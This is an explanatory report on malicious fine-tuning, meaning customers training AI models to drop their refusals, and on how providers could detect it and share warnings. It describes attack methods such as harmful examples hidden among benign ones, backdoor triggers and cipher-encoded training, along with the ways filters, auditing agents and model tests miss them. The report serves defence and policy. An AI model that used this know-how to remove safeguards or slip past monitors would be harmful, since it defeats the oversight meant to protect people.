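# Sharing threat intelligence about malicious fine-tuning across AI providers

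## Fine-tuning services, their abuse, and what providers could share

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a language model to write discharge letters in its house style, and a bank might fine-tune one to read company filings better. Most customers lack the hardware or staff to do this, so several companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of a model on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet.

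Customers can also use fine-tuning services to remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computers. Malicious fine-tuning means deliberately training a model to help with harm that its developer trained it to refuse, which a customer can do by uploading examples of the model complying. A provider that notices can reject the job and close the account, but the customer can then go to a competitor that doesn't know what happened. Security teams in other industries narrow gaps like this by sharing warnings, known as threat intelligence. AI companies already share warnings about some related threats, but there is no publicly known exchange devoted to malicious fine-tuning.

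### From upload to hosted model

A hypothetical customer, Norwell Data, opens an account with provider A. Its owner tells A that the company wants a support chatbot for software users. Of the 1,000 example conversations in the training file, 900 are ordinary support exchanges. In the other 100, a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant helps.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the next steps on one large service. The customer picks a base model and uploads a text file with one conversation per line, each containing the answers the model should learn to give. The service automatically checks the file's format, encoding and size, which must be under 512 MB. A job needs at least ten examples, but Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good ones and says that hundreds or thousands work best. The customer can change a few settings, such as the number of times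 training passes through the file, or keep the defaults. Training takes minutes to hours. The service shortens it by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small part of the model. After each pass, the service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that point. The customer deploys one of these checkpoints, pays for hosting by the hour, and sends it prompts like any other model.

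Providers can test a tuned model before handing it over. Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it releases a checkpoint from a paused job. A March 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum concerns a job that failed during a stage named "moderation eval refusals_v3", which suggests that OpenAI checks whether a tuned model still refuses. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also describes an automatic evaluation after training, but the customer has to switch it on.

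In ordinary chat, a provider sees one request at a time and has to guess its purpose. Norwell, by contrast, has given Provider A a written specification of the behaviour it wants in advance, including the answers. Provider A also knows the training settings, holds the altered model and can test it before Norwell does. Once the model is running, Provider A can in principle monitor the prompts too. Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the start-up Thinking Machines, lets customers send test prompts to a model during training (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which can give the provider further evidence of intent, such as repeated checks on whether the model still refuses requests.

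AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes a method in which the customer supplies prompts and a grading function instead of example answers, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. The prompts could look innocent while the grader rewards compliance, so an exchange built only around training files would miss this abuse.

Customers of Microsoft's service can fine-tune a model that they have already fine-tuned, so a later comparison of one file may cover only part of what the model learned. They can also delete their uploaded files, so A needs to keep its own record if it wants to recognise Norwell's data in future.

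### Who sells fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI, one of the best-known sellers, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, it closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, to existing customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, it will accept no new jobs, even from active customers. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a maliciously tuned model would not disappear on the closing date.

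Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models on other companies' platforms. As of May 2026, Microsoft offered training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview. It also offered training on open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. davevoutila (2026), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could continue training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Amazon lets customers fine-tune its own Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning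 in Amazon Bedrock*. Thinking Machines earns its revenue from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, according to Fortune (2026).

The company that fine-tunes a model for a customer is often not the company that built it. If Norwell tried its file on Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon would hold the evidence, while Anthropic would have the strongest interest in seeing it. The models available for fine-tuning also tend to be older than the developer's newest ones. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and Google was already selling Gemini 4 models when it opened tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This lag limits what an attacker gains from a big developer's service. The limit is weaker at Tinker, which by December 2025 could train Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

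### Why training weakens refusals

A model's refusals come from training, and later training can overwrite them. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The developer first aligns the model, using example answers and then human judgements of its outputs, until it reliably refuses harmful requests. The provider then fine-tunes it on the customer's data in a much lighter round of training. Because alignment is expensive, the provider does not repeat it afterwards and assumes that the refusals will survive.

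A model's refusals may not survive fine-tuning, even when the customer means no harm. The training rewards the model only for matching the customer's examples. If none of them calls for a refusal, nothing in the process preserves the tendency to refuse, and the adjustments that improve customer-support answers can also weaken it. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless data alone made a model comply with harmful prompts.

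Researchers have known about the deliberate version for some time. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, credit several papers, including an early one by Qi and colleagues (2024), with showing that a small amount of harmful data in a customer's file can undo a model's safeguards. Liu and colleagues also measured the effect on open-weight models. They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, varied the share of harmful ones, and counted how often the model responded unsafely to malicious instructions it had not seen before. The rate was 15.1% after fine-tuning on clean data, 21.0% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and 27.6% at 10%, which is Norwell's mixture. It fell to 25.8% at 15%, so it did not rise steadily with the share of harmful examples. The comparison with clean fine-tuning isolates the effect of the harmful examples but does not measure how much the harmless ones weakened the safeguards.

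Hossain and colleagues describe two methods of attack that are subtler than uploading a file of openly harmful material. An attacker can blend a few harmful examples into ordinary data, or plant a backdoor that changes the model's behavior only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. Because a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, it can pass a casual safety check.

Intent is therefore the hard part of the definition to apply. A careless customer and a malicious one can end up with similar models, and a researcher testing the provider's checks may upload the same file as a criminal. Whether a provider can tell them apart depends on how good its detection is. The difference may hardly matter to the provider's own decision on a job, since it can decline to host an unsafe model whoever made it, but it matters a great deal once the provider shares a customer's name with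 other companies.

### Laboratory results and real cases

Searches of the public record turn up no documented case of a customer maliciously fine-tuning a model on a commercial service. The evidence that such attacks work comes from researchers who carried them out. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that no customer has done it, because providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 under seven headings, from cyber operations to weapons, and fine-tuning abuse is not one of them. But Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as a complete list. It would also have little fine-tuning abuse to report, because the only Claude model on Amazon's fine-tuning list is two and a half years old.

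The nearest real event was a break-in rather than a customer's training job. In November 2026 an intruder broke into Prime Intellect, a company that hosts models, and replaced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with an "abliterated" copy, meaning one modified to reduce or remove refusals. The copy answered customers' requests for just over two days. In *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the company reports that refusals fell from 98 to 1 on a test of 100 harmful prompts, and from 198 to none on another of 240. Scores on two tests of general ability did not change, so a customer who checked only the quality of the answers would not have noticed the replacement.

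Models stripped of their refusals are fairly common outside fine-tuning services. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, under labels such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". So people do want models without refusals, and those content with an open-weight model don't need to go to the trouble Norwell did.

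The idea that malicious fine-tuning customers move from provider A to provider B is an inference, though investigators have seen other kinds of abusers do it. The best evidence concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a competitor's outputs in violation of that competitor's terms. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes firms that deliberately spread their work over several providers to avoid detection at any single point, and that switch automatically to another route after a block. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Distillers have large budgets and need enormous numbers of requests, so they have more reason to use several providers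 than someone who needs one successful training job. Still, trying B is an obvious next step for a customer whom A has refused.

### What provider A could pass on

Provider A can share three kinds of information with its competitors. It can send indicators, which are pieces of data, such as a file hash or a payment detail, that suggest a known threat is present. It can send the examples in Norwell's attack dataset. Or it can name Norwell as a banned customer. Similar cooperation has worked against malware. In a case it called ScopeCreep, OpenAI credited quick reporting and close work with industry partners, who took down the malicious code repository.

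The "Pyramid of Pain", a framework from network security, helps estimate how long each item would stay useful. The security specialist David Bianco proposed it in March 2013 and developed it a few days later in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). It ranks the traces an attacker leaves by how much trouble blocking them causes the attacker. File hashes and internet addresses are at the bottom, because an attacker can change them with almost no effort. Web domains come next, then distinctive traces left on networks and machines, then the attacker's software tools. The attacker's methods are at the top, because blocking them forces the attacker to learn new ones. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents a method that builds on this framework.

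Bianco was writing about intrusions into company networks, so placing fine-tuning data on the pyramid takes some judgement. The table gives one reasonable placement, ordered from easiest to change to hardest.

| What A could share | Nearest level of the pyramid | What Norwell must do to avoid a match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash of the training file | Hash values | Change one character |
| Internet address, email address, account name | Internet addresses | Open a new account over another connection |
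| Payment card, phone number, web domain | Domain names | Obtain new ones, at some cost and delay |
| Trigger phrase, repeated instructions, unusual settings | Network and host artifacts | Work out which trace gave it away and alter it |
| Fingerprint of the dataset | Tools | Rewrite or replace much of the data |
| The dataset itself, or a description of the method | Methods | Find another way to train the refusals out |

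A hash is a short code computed from a file. With an ordinary hash, any change to the file produces an unrelated code. A fingerprint is designed so that similar data still match after small changes. Bianco placed the malware equivalent, the fuzzy hash, at the level of tools for that reason. That level may be too high for training data in 2026, because a language model can reword a thousand examples in minutes, whereas rewriting a program takes skill. Microsoft's own service even includes a feature for generating training data.

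Overall, simple indicators are the easiest for an attacker to change and attack datasets the hardest, because a recipient can learn the attack method from a dataset. Banned customers fall in between, depending on whether "customer" means an account or a verified legal identity. Sharing details of a banned account has little value. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three distillation campaigns, which suggests that a determined group can readily replace banned accounts. A verified legal identity is much harder to replace, but the pyramid has no level for it. Resellers complicate this further because the account holder may not be the person misusing the model. In November 2026 Google began letting resellers label their requests with an anonymised identifier for each end user, so that it can trace a violation to one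 person without acting against the whole account.

The pyramid ranks indicators only by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Indicators that are easy to change can still be very accurate. Bianco calls hashes the most accurate type, because two different files almost never share one. Internet addresses are also easy to change, but they are prone to false alarms. A sensible exchange would still include hashes, to catch attackers who do not bother to change anything.

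Suppose that A rejects Norwell's job and closes the account, and a week later the owner applies to provider B as Norwell Analytics, with a new email address and the same payment card. The owner converts the file to the layout B's service expects, shuffles the lines and rewords the 100 harmful examples. The old email address no longer matches, and neither does A's exact hash, which the conversion alone would have changed. The card number matches, if A shared it and B is allowed to check it. A fingerprint of the whole dataset would probably match too, because the owner did not reword the 900 harmless conversations. But if those came from a public collection, innocent customers' files would also match. A description of the method would prompt B to look for a small share of harmful examples in an ordinary-looking file, whoever sent it.

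Even with all of this information, B would not know whether Norwell's owner acted deliberately. The 100 examples might have come from a purchased dataset that nobody read. B would be relying on A's judgement of the owner's intent and whatever evidence A had for it.

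## How providers detect malicious fine-tuning, and how certain they can be

Provider A can look for abuse at five points in Norwell's job: when Norwell opens the account, when the file arrives, during training, when the model is finished, and while Norwell uses it. Later points give stronger evidence of intent, but by then the customer is closer to having a working model. So a provider that stops a job early tends to have weaker evidence to share.

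### Checking the customer and the file

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require Tinker's customers to give accurate account and payment details. A dishonest customer will agree to this anyway, so the provider still needs to check. OpenAI has ended up with a stricter filter, because everyone still training on the service it is closing has an account history. The most useful thing Norwell gives A at sign-up is probably its stated purpose. "A support chatbot" proves nothing by itself, but a reviewer can compare the file with it.

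Some providers then screen the file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If the scan finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer isn't charged and gets a message listing the categories detected. Norwell's 100 examples are openly harmful, so a scan like this might stop them, depending on their subject. None of Microsoft's four categories is specifically about computer crime.

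These scans check each example separately, which a careful attacker can exploit. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran a set of attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing in most of them. One dataset hid about 10 adversarial examples among 990 from HelpSteer, a public collection of harmless material. The filter flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer's examples, all false positives, and none of the hidden ones. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that detection fell substantially when harmful content was placed inside ordinary examples.

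Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring an example's effect on the model instead of its wording. *DataShield* (2026) describes a filter that estimates how far each example would push the model's internal state towards compliance, and picks out the worst before training. The filter works on ordinary public datasets, where nobody meant any harm, so it is much less useful for accusing someone of malice than for keeping models safe.

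### Safeguards during training

A provider can also change the training itself so that harmful examples have less influence. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in two steps. Before offering the model for fine-tuning, the provider adjusts it so that small changes to its parameters barely affect how it handles harmful examples. Those examples then have little influence on the model when the customer's training begins. During training, an algorithm gives less weight to examples that look harmful and more to the rest. In the experiments, this reduced the damage from harmful data while the model still learned the customer's task.

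Microsoft and OpenAI don't mention a safeguard of this kind in their accounts of their safety checks. If A adopted one, it could make Norwell's model safer without learning that Norwell had attacked it. A could also log the examples that the algorithm gave low weights and ask a person to read them, so the weights might serve as evidence. But Nguyen and colleagues designed the method to protect the model whether the customer included harmful data deliberately or by accident, so a low weight is weak evidence of intent.

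### Testing the finished model

OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model after training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks it if the rate of harmful answers exceeds an acceptable level. Google Cloud offers an optional evaluation that measures whatever the customer chooses, and the example in its instructions grades fluency.

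OpenAI and Microsoft both tell the customer which categories failed. Honest customers need this information to repair their data, but attackers can use it to learn what the test measures. However, if a customer responds to a rejection by disguising the harmful examples instead of removing them, the new upload is better evidence of intent than the first.

A may have trouble proving any of this later. Microsoft does not store training data in connection with its evaluations and logs only whether a model is deployable. This protects customers' privacy, but a provider working the same way would need some other record to explain to a competitor why it had rejected Norwell.

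The verdict can also be wrong in either direction. Backdoored models can pass a standard test, and so can some other maliciously fine-tuned models. Egler and colleagues saw the full effect of several of their attacks only after they adapted the test prompts to match the training data. A model can also fail although its owner did nothing wrong. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports on three open-weight models fine-tuned on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions. After fine-tuning, their answers to dangerous requests scored between 0.20 and 0.30 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, substantially higher than before.

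Sometimes a fine-tuned model fails a safety evaluation because the evaluation is faulty. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer fine-tuning a model to plan data analysis reported that a dataset that had previously passed was now failing with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. If OpenAI had been automatically sending flags to competitors, it would have had to retract this one.

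Unlike most outside testers, a provider always holds the model as it was before training, so it can look for what changed. One technique exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs until rare behaviour becomes common enough to see. *CANARY* (2026) tests this technique on models trained with varying shares of harmful medical advice. The technique first produced harmful answers when the share reached 7.5%. At 10%, Norwell's share, 4 of 30 prompts (13.3%) produced harmful answers. Models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random text produced none. CANARY's own detector, which reads the model's internal activity, also gave no signal on those two controls. These results are encouraging, but two controls are few, and the Dolly result shows that other harmless data can do real damage.

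Comparisons like these are still research tools. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites work arguing that models trained on one narrow behaviour are unrealistically easy to detect, so tests on them overstate how well the method works. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares several ways of finding backdoors, including backdoors built to evade particular methods, and describes its score as a way to evaluate methods and "not a detector".

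### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler and colleagues combined several of these checks. They gave an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, the training file and both versions of the model, and asked it to rate the job's risk from 0 to 10. The agent could read examples one at a time or get a summary of the whole file, ask both models the same question and compare the answers, and write and run code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, either as written or adapted to any attack it suspected from the data.

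The test set contained 13 fine-tuned models, all made from OpenAI models through OpenAI's own service. Eight came from published attacks and five from harmless datasets, including a protein database and text in Kashmiri. To make the task hard, the researchers chose attacks that had got past existing defences. The agent audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attack models and 100 of harmless ones.

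With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless audits. At the same false-positive rate, it detected 23.1% when it could only read the data and 19.4% when it could only run the standard benchmark. Combining the tools helped because the agent could notice a suspicious pattern in the file, prompt the tuned model in that pattern, and see whether it complied with requests that the original model refused. The summary tool mattered for the dataset with 1% adversarial examples, because an agent reading a few lines at random would usually miss them. They should be easier to find in Norwell's file, where they make up 10%.

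The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain because it represents a single false alarm in 100 audits. Even if the audits were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. They were not fully independent, because the agent audited the same five datasets repeatedly. The headline detection rate also depends on allowing that one false alarm. With none allowed, the same set-up detected only 6.2% of attacks. Other set-ups did better under this stricter standard. Without the summary and coding tools, the agent detected 45.3% of attacks. When a second-level agent reviewed ten audits before giving its own score, it detected 49.4% with only the data and the two models to work with.

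The detection rate is also an average over eight attacks. Some were far harder for the agent to detect than others, and a real attacker can choose one of those. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to try data that the agent can't understand, or data that contains instructions to the agent. Their attempts to distract it failed. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the models on sale in late 2026. A newer model might detect more attacks, but attackers have newer models too.

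Cost is unlikely to stop a provider from using such an agent. A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job, though the fuller set-ups cost more.

### Monitoring the model in use

Google's *abuse monitoring* page describes automated classifiers that look for violations, and the logging of prompts for investigation when the classifiers find suspicious activity. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to monitor customers' use and data, by automated or manual review, but doesn't commit to doing so. It may also let customers download models they have trained, and customers can run those models where the company can't see their prompts.

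Encoded data is especially hard to monitor. An attacker can teach a model a private code during fine-tuning and then ask for harmful help in that code, so neither the training file nor the later conversation looks dangerous to a person or a filter. Youstra and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, on harmless datasets and on data in seven codes, and tested four ways of spotting harmful requests to the resulting models.

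The researchers' own method was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The idea is that a model that can decode a prompt must represent its meaning internally, even if the text looks innocent. The researchers trained the probe on some codes and tested it on others. The table gives the share of harmful encoded prompts that each method identified.

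| Method | Easiest code | Hardest code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.2% | 0% |
| A separate, unmodified frontier model | 100% | 45.8% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 99.9% | 87.4% |
| The probe | 100% | 96.8% |

The probe identified more than 99% of the prompts, averaged over the seven codes, with codes that were absent from its training, including one of an entirely new type. The moderation filter was useless on these prompts. The separate frontier model did well on most codes but badly on one, despite instructions to watch for encoded messages.

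The probe's 99% is not the chance that a flagged customer is guilty. The encoded test prompts were all harmful, so the experiment did not show whether the probe would also flag harmless encoded requests. Youstra and colleagues describe its false-positive rates as low to moderate. They did not test attackers who adapt to the probe, and a probe trained only on plain text performed poorly on encoded text. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, so provider A can use it while hosting the model but not on a copy the customer takes away.

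### What one flag is worth

Almost all fine-tuning customers are presumably honest, and this affects how likely a flag is to be correct more than the quality of the detector does. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 jobs are malicious, which is an assumption because nobody has published the real number. At the rates Egler and colleagues measured, a detector would catch about 6 of the 10 malicious jobs and also flag 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. About 6 of the 1,006 flags, or 0.6%, would be correct.

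The calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before any test, the odds that a job is malicious are 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.562 / 0.01 = 56.2. The odds are then about 1 to 178, so the flagged customer is still almost certainly innocent.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumptions. If 100 in 100,000 jobs were malicious, the share would be about 5%, and if 1,000 were, it would be about 36%. If the true false-positive rate were 5%, which the audits can't rule out, the share in the original example would fall to about 0.1%.

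Suppose that every customer A flags then goes to provider B, and that B's detector has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. A second flag multiplies the odds by 56.2 again, to about 1 to 3, or a probability of 24%. The best statistical argument for sharing flags is that two flags can be a serious lead even when each is nearly worthless alone.

The argument assumes that providers' detectors make errors independently, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Providers may buy the same moderation filter, use the same public benchmarks, or build their auditing agents on the same model. Even different detectors can flag the same harmless files. In the auditing study, the agent tended to give high scores to the model trained on the protein database because it mistook the data for false medical information. If Norwell were an honest biology company with a file like that, B's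 agent would probably make the same mistake. Tests of the finished model have the same problem, since fine-tuning on Dolly weakened all three models in that experiment even though they came from two different developers.

The next table shows how much this matters. Its last row assumes that B repeats half of A's false alarms and 90% of A's correct flags. Both figures are invented for illustration.

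| | Malicious jobs | Harmless jobs | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by A | 5.6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Flagged by A and B, independent errors | 3.2 | 10 | 24% |
| Flagged by A and B, shared errors | 5.1 | 500 | 1% |

If A and B tend to make the same errors, B's flag adds almost no evidence to A's. Sharing intelligence can itself cause this overlap. If A tells B about Norwell first, B's staff may lower their threshold or read an ambiguous file less charitably, so their flag partly repeats A's. Norwell's move to B after A refused it is also weak evidence of malice, since an innocent customer whose job A wrongly rejected would look for another provider too.

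### Which cases are fit to send

An exchange would need to grade each warning by certainty. No provider is known to publish a scale for fine-tuning cases, but the evidence above suggests three grades: an automatic flag, a human-reviewed case and confirmed abuse.

An automatic flag means a detector's score crossed a threshold and nobody has reviewed the case. A should not send these flags to another company with customers' names attached. If 0.6% of flagged customers are malicious, a list of 1,006 would include about 1,000 innocent ones. A can still act on a flag itself by holding the job until someone reviews it, because a mistaken hold only delays the job and A can reverse it.

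In a human-reviewed case, someone has read the flagged examples, compared the two models' answers and checked the file against the customer's stated purpose. A reviewer would see at once that Norwell's 100 dangerous conversations don't belong in a support chatbot's training data. But review is slow. At half an hour each, 1,006 flags would take one person about three months. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they upheld 90% of the real cases and dismissed 99% of the false ones, only about a third of the cases they upheld would be malicious. They can miss things too. *Diff Mining* describes a contest in which an auditing team had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and classified one of the five correctly. That task was different from reading Norwell's file, and probably harder.

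However, a reviewer can be much more certain about the data than about the customer's intent. The 100 examples teach a model to help with something dangerous whether Norwell's owner wrote them or bought them without reading them. So A can share a reviewed case, marked as suspected abuse, if it includes only what the review established: a description of the harmful examples or the method, or a fingerprint that lets others match the data. A should leave out the customer's name while intent is in doubt.

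Confirmed abuse needs evidence of what the customer meant to do, such as logged prompts in which Norwell's owner uses the tuned model for the harm it was trained to assist, an admission, or repeated uploads of the same harmful examples, better disguised each time. Only this grade justifies naming Norwell to B, and even then A would need a legal basis. It will also be the rarest grade, because a provider that blocks the model before deployment, as it should, cannot see how the customer would have used it. Many real attackers will therefore never be graded above the middle level.

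Whatever the grade, A should say which checks led to the case and whether someone else had already told it about the customer. Without that information, B can't tell whether its own flag is independent evidence or a repeat of the same mistake.

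## Matching known training data with hashes and fingerprints

Suppose a reviewer at provider A has read Norwell's 100 harmful examples and confirmed that they teach a model to help with something dangerous. Provider A wants to help other providers recognise those examples if they turn up again, without sending the text itself. Technology companies already do this for images of child sexual abuse, terrorist videos, and intimate pictures posted without consent, by checking uploads against shared databases of hashes. These databases are the best available precedent for matching training data.

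### How picture matching works

An ordinary (cryptographic) hash changes completely if someone saves a picture at a slightly lower quality. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) describes cryptographic hashes as having very high precision (the share of matches that are correct) but low recall (the share of copies that the method finds). They are also quick to compute and take up little space.

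Perceptual hashes are fingerprints that give similar codes to pictures that look alike. They give up some precision for better recall. *Perceptual hashing technology*, a guide from the British communications regulator Ofcom, places the two best-known types in different families. Microsoft's PhotoDNA divides a picture into blocks, calculates numbers that describe each block, and joins the numbers into one code. Meta's PDQ breaks the picture down into waves of light and dark and calculates the code from those waves.

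To make PDQ's 256-bit code, the software shrinks the picture, measures 256 of these waves, and writes a 1 for each measurement above the median and a 0 for the rest. Half the bits in any code are therefore ones, and the codes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average. The code of a copy saved at lower quality usually differs from the original's in only a few bits. According to pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, PDQ's documentation suggests treating two codes as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. A company can raise that threshold to catch more altered copies, but it will also get more false matches. The documentation also suggests discarding codes with a low quality score, because a nearly blank picture has too little detail to identify.

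People can build two pictures that look nothing alike but have nearly the same perceptual hash. A match is therefore a reason for someone to look at the picture, but it doesn't prove what the picture shows.

### Who decides what goes into a database

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has the most careful process for adding hashes to its shared list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts look at an image or video at least three times to confirm that it shows child sexual abuse before they add its hash. They also label files with details such as the type of content and the child's estimated age range. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to receive them. Companies also contribute hashes, and Google had contributed 2,643,419 by early 2025, according to its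 *Transparency Report*.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does similar work in Britain. According to its *All-time hash data*, assessors view and grade every image, and a separate team checks their grading. The foundation added 317,101 images and videos in 2025 (*Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*).

Other databases rely on the person in the picture. Adults can use StopNCII.org, which the British charity SWGfL runs, to submit hashes of intimate images that they don't want online. Participating platforms can then look for copies without having seen the original. In November 2025 the service was protecting 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and had supported more than 785,000 cases, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). NCMEC's Take It Down does the same for images taken before the person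 turned 18. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos. These services don't need an analyst because the person asking knows what the picture shows and whether they agreed to its release, but nobody can vouch for training data in this way.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry non-profit, is the closest model for AI providers because its members create the database entries themselves. A company that finds terrorist material computes a hash, labels it and submits it. The material must fit shared criteria, which originally covered only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list. GIFCT later added attackers' own recordings, manifestos and branded propaganda.

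GIFCT (2025) counted about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, representing about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts. About 91% of the hashes were labelled by type of behaviour. Three-quarters of these labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, and about 5% were for recruitment and instruction, the category most like harmful training data.

Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, and 24 platforms were using it or connecting to it at the end of 2024. Each company reviews matched content on its own platform and applies its own rules, and a match triggers no action automatically. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), so at least one AI developer now belongs to an organisation that shares hashes.

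GIFCT's members can remove their own entries after a review, after another member disagrees, or when terrorists start using the material differently. Members may also remove a hash once they have deleted the original, presumably because they can no longer check it. A fine-tuning provider that doesn't keep customers' training data would have the same problem, because it would have nothing to check if another provider questioned an entry.

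| Database | Who decides on an entry | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Its analysts, after at least three reviews | 12.1 million hashes (end of 2025) |
| StopNCII | The person in the image | 2 million images (November 2025) |
| GIFCT | The member company that found the material | 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 items (end of 2024) |

NCMEC can review an entry three times because it holds the image. GIFCT holds no originals, so it depends on members to correct one another. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, most of it agreement. An exchange of training-data hashes would probably have the same weakness, since providers would be reluctant to give customers' files to a central body.

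### What a wrong entry or a loose match can do

In February 2022, adult performers who worked with competitors of the subscription site OnlyFans sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans. According to ClassAction.org's *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans 'Blacklisted' Certain Adult Performers* (2025), they alleged that Meta had falsely classed them as dangerous individuals and submitted hashes of their content to the shared terrorism database, and that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to do this. They claimed that social media platforms then hid or deleted their posts and that they lost customers as a result.

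The court dismissed OnlyFans's parent company from the case in August 2023 because it had no jurisdiction over the British firm (Bloomberg Law, *OnlyFans Wins Dismissal in Instagram Traffic Conspiracy Case*, 2023). In its request for judgment without a trial, Meta (2024) argued that there had been no bribes and that there was no evidence of anyone misusing its terrorism tools. In September 2024, Judge William Alsup ruled for Meta, finding that the performers had "failed to find any proof" and that there was "no choice", despite Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" for its list of dangerous organisations and individuals.

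The case shows how much someone would have to prove after a wrong entry, although it is not evidence that anyone abused GIFCT's database. GIFCT's hashes have no link to the original platform or user. This protects privacy, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to discover whether the database contains their content, who entered it or why. An honest customer of provider A would face the same difficulty if A entered the customer's examples by mistake. Provider B would reject the file, and the customer might never learn that A was the cause. A could make such mistakes easier to correct by recording who approved each entry and on what evidence.

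Loose matching can produce many false matches even when every entry is correct. Amazon scans public web data for known images of child sexual abuse before training its own models. In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said this scanning produced 1,098,047 possible matches in 2025, all of which it reported to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671. Amazon didn't name the matching technique in its letter, but a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company had intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold", which suggests some form of similarity matching.

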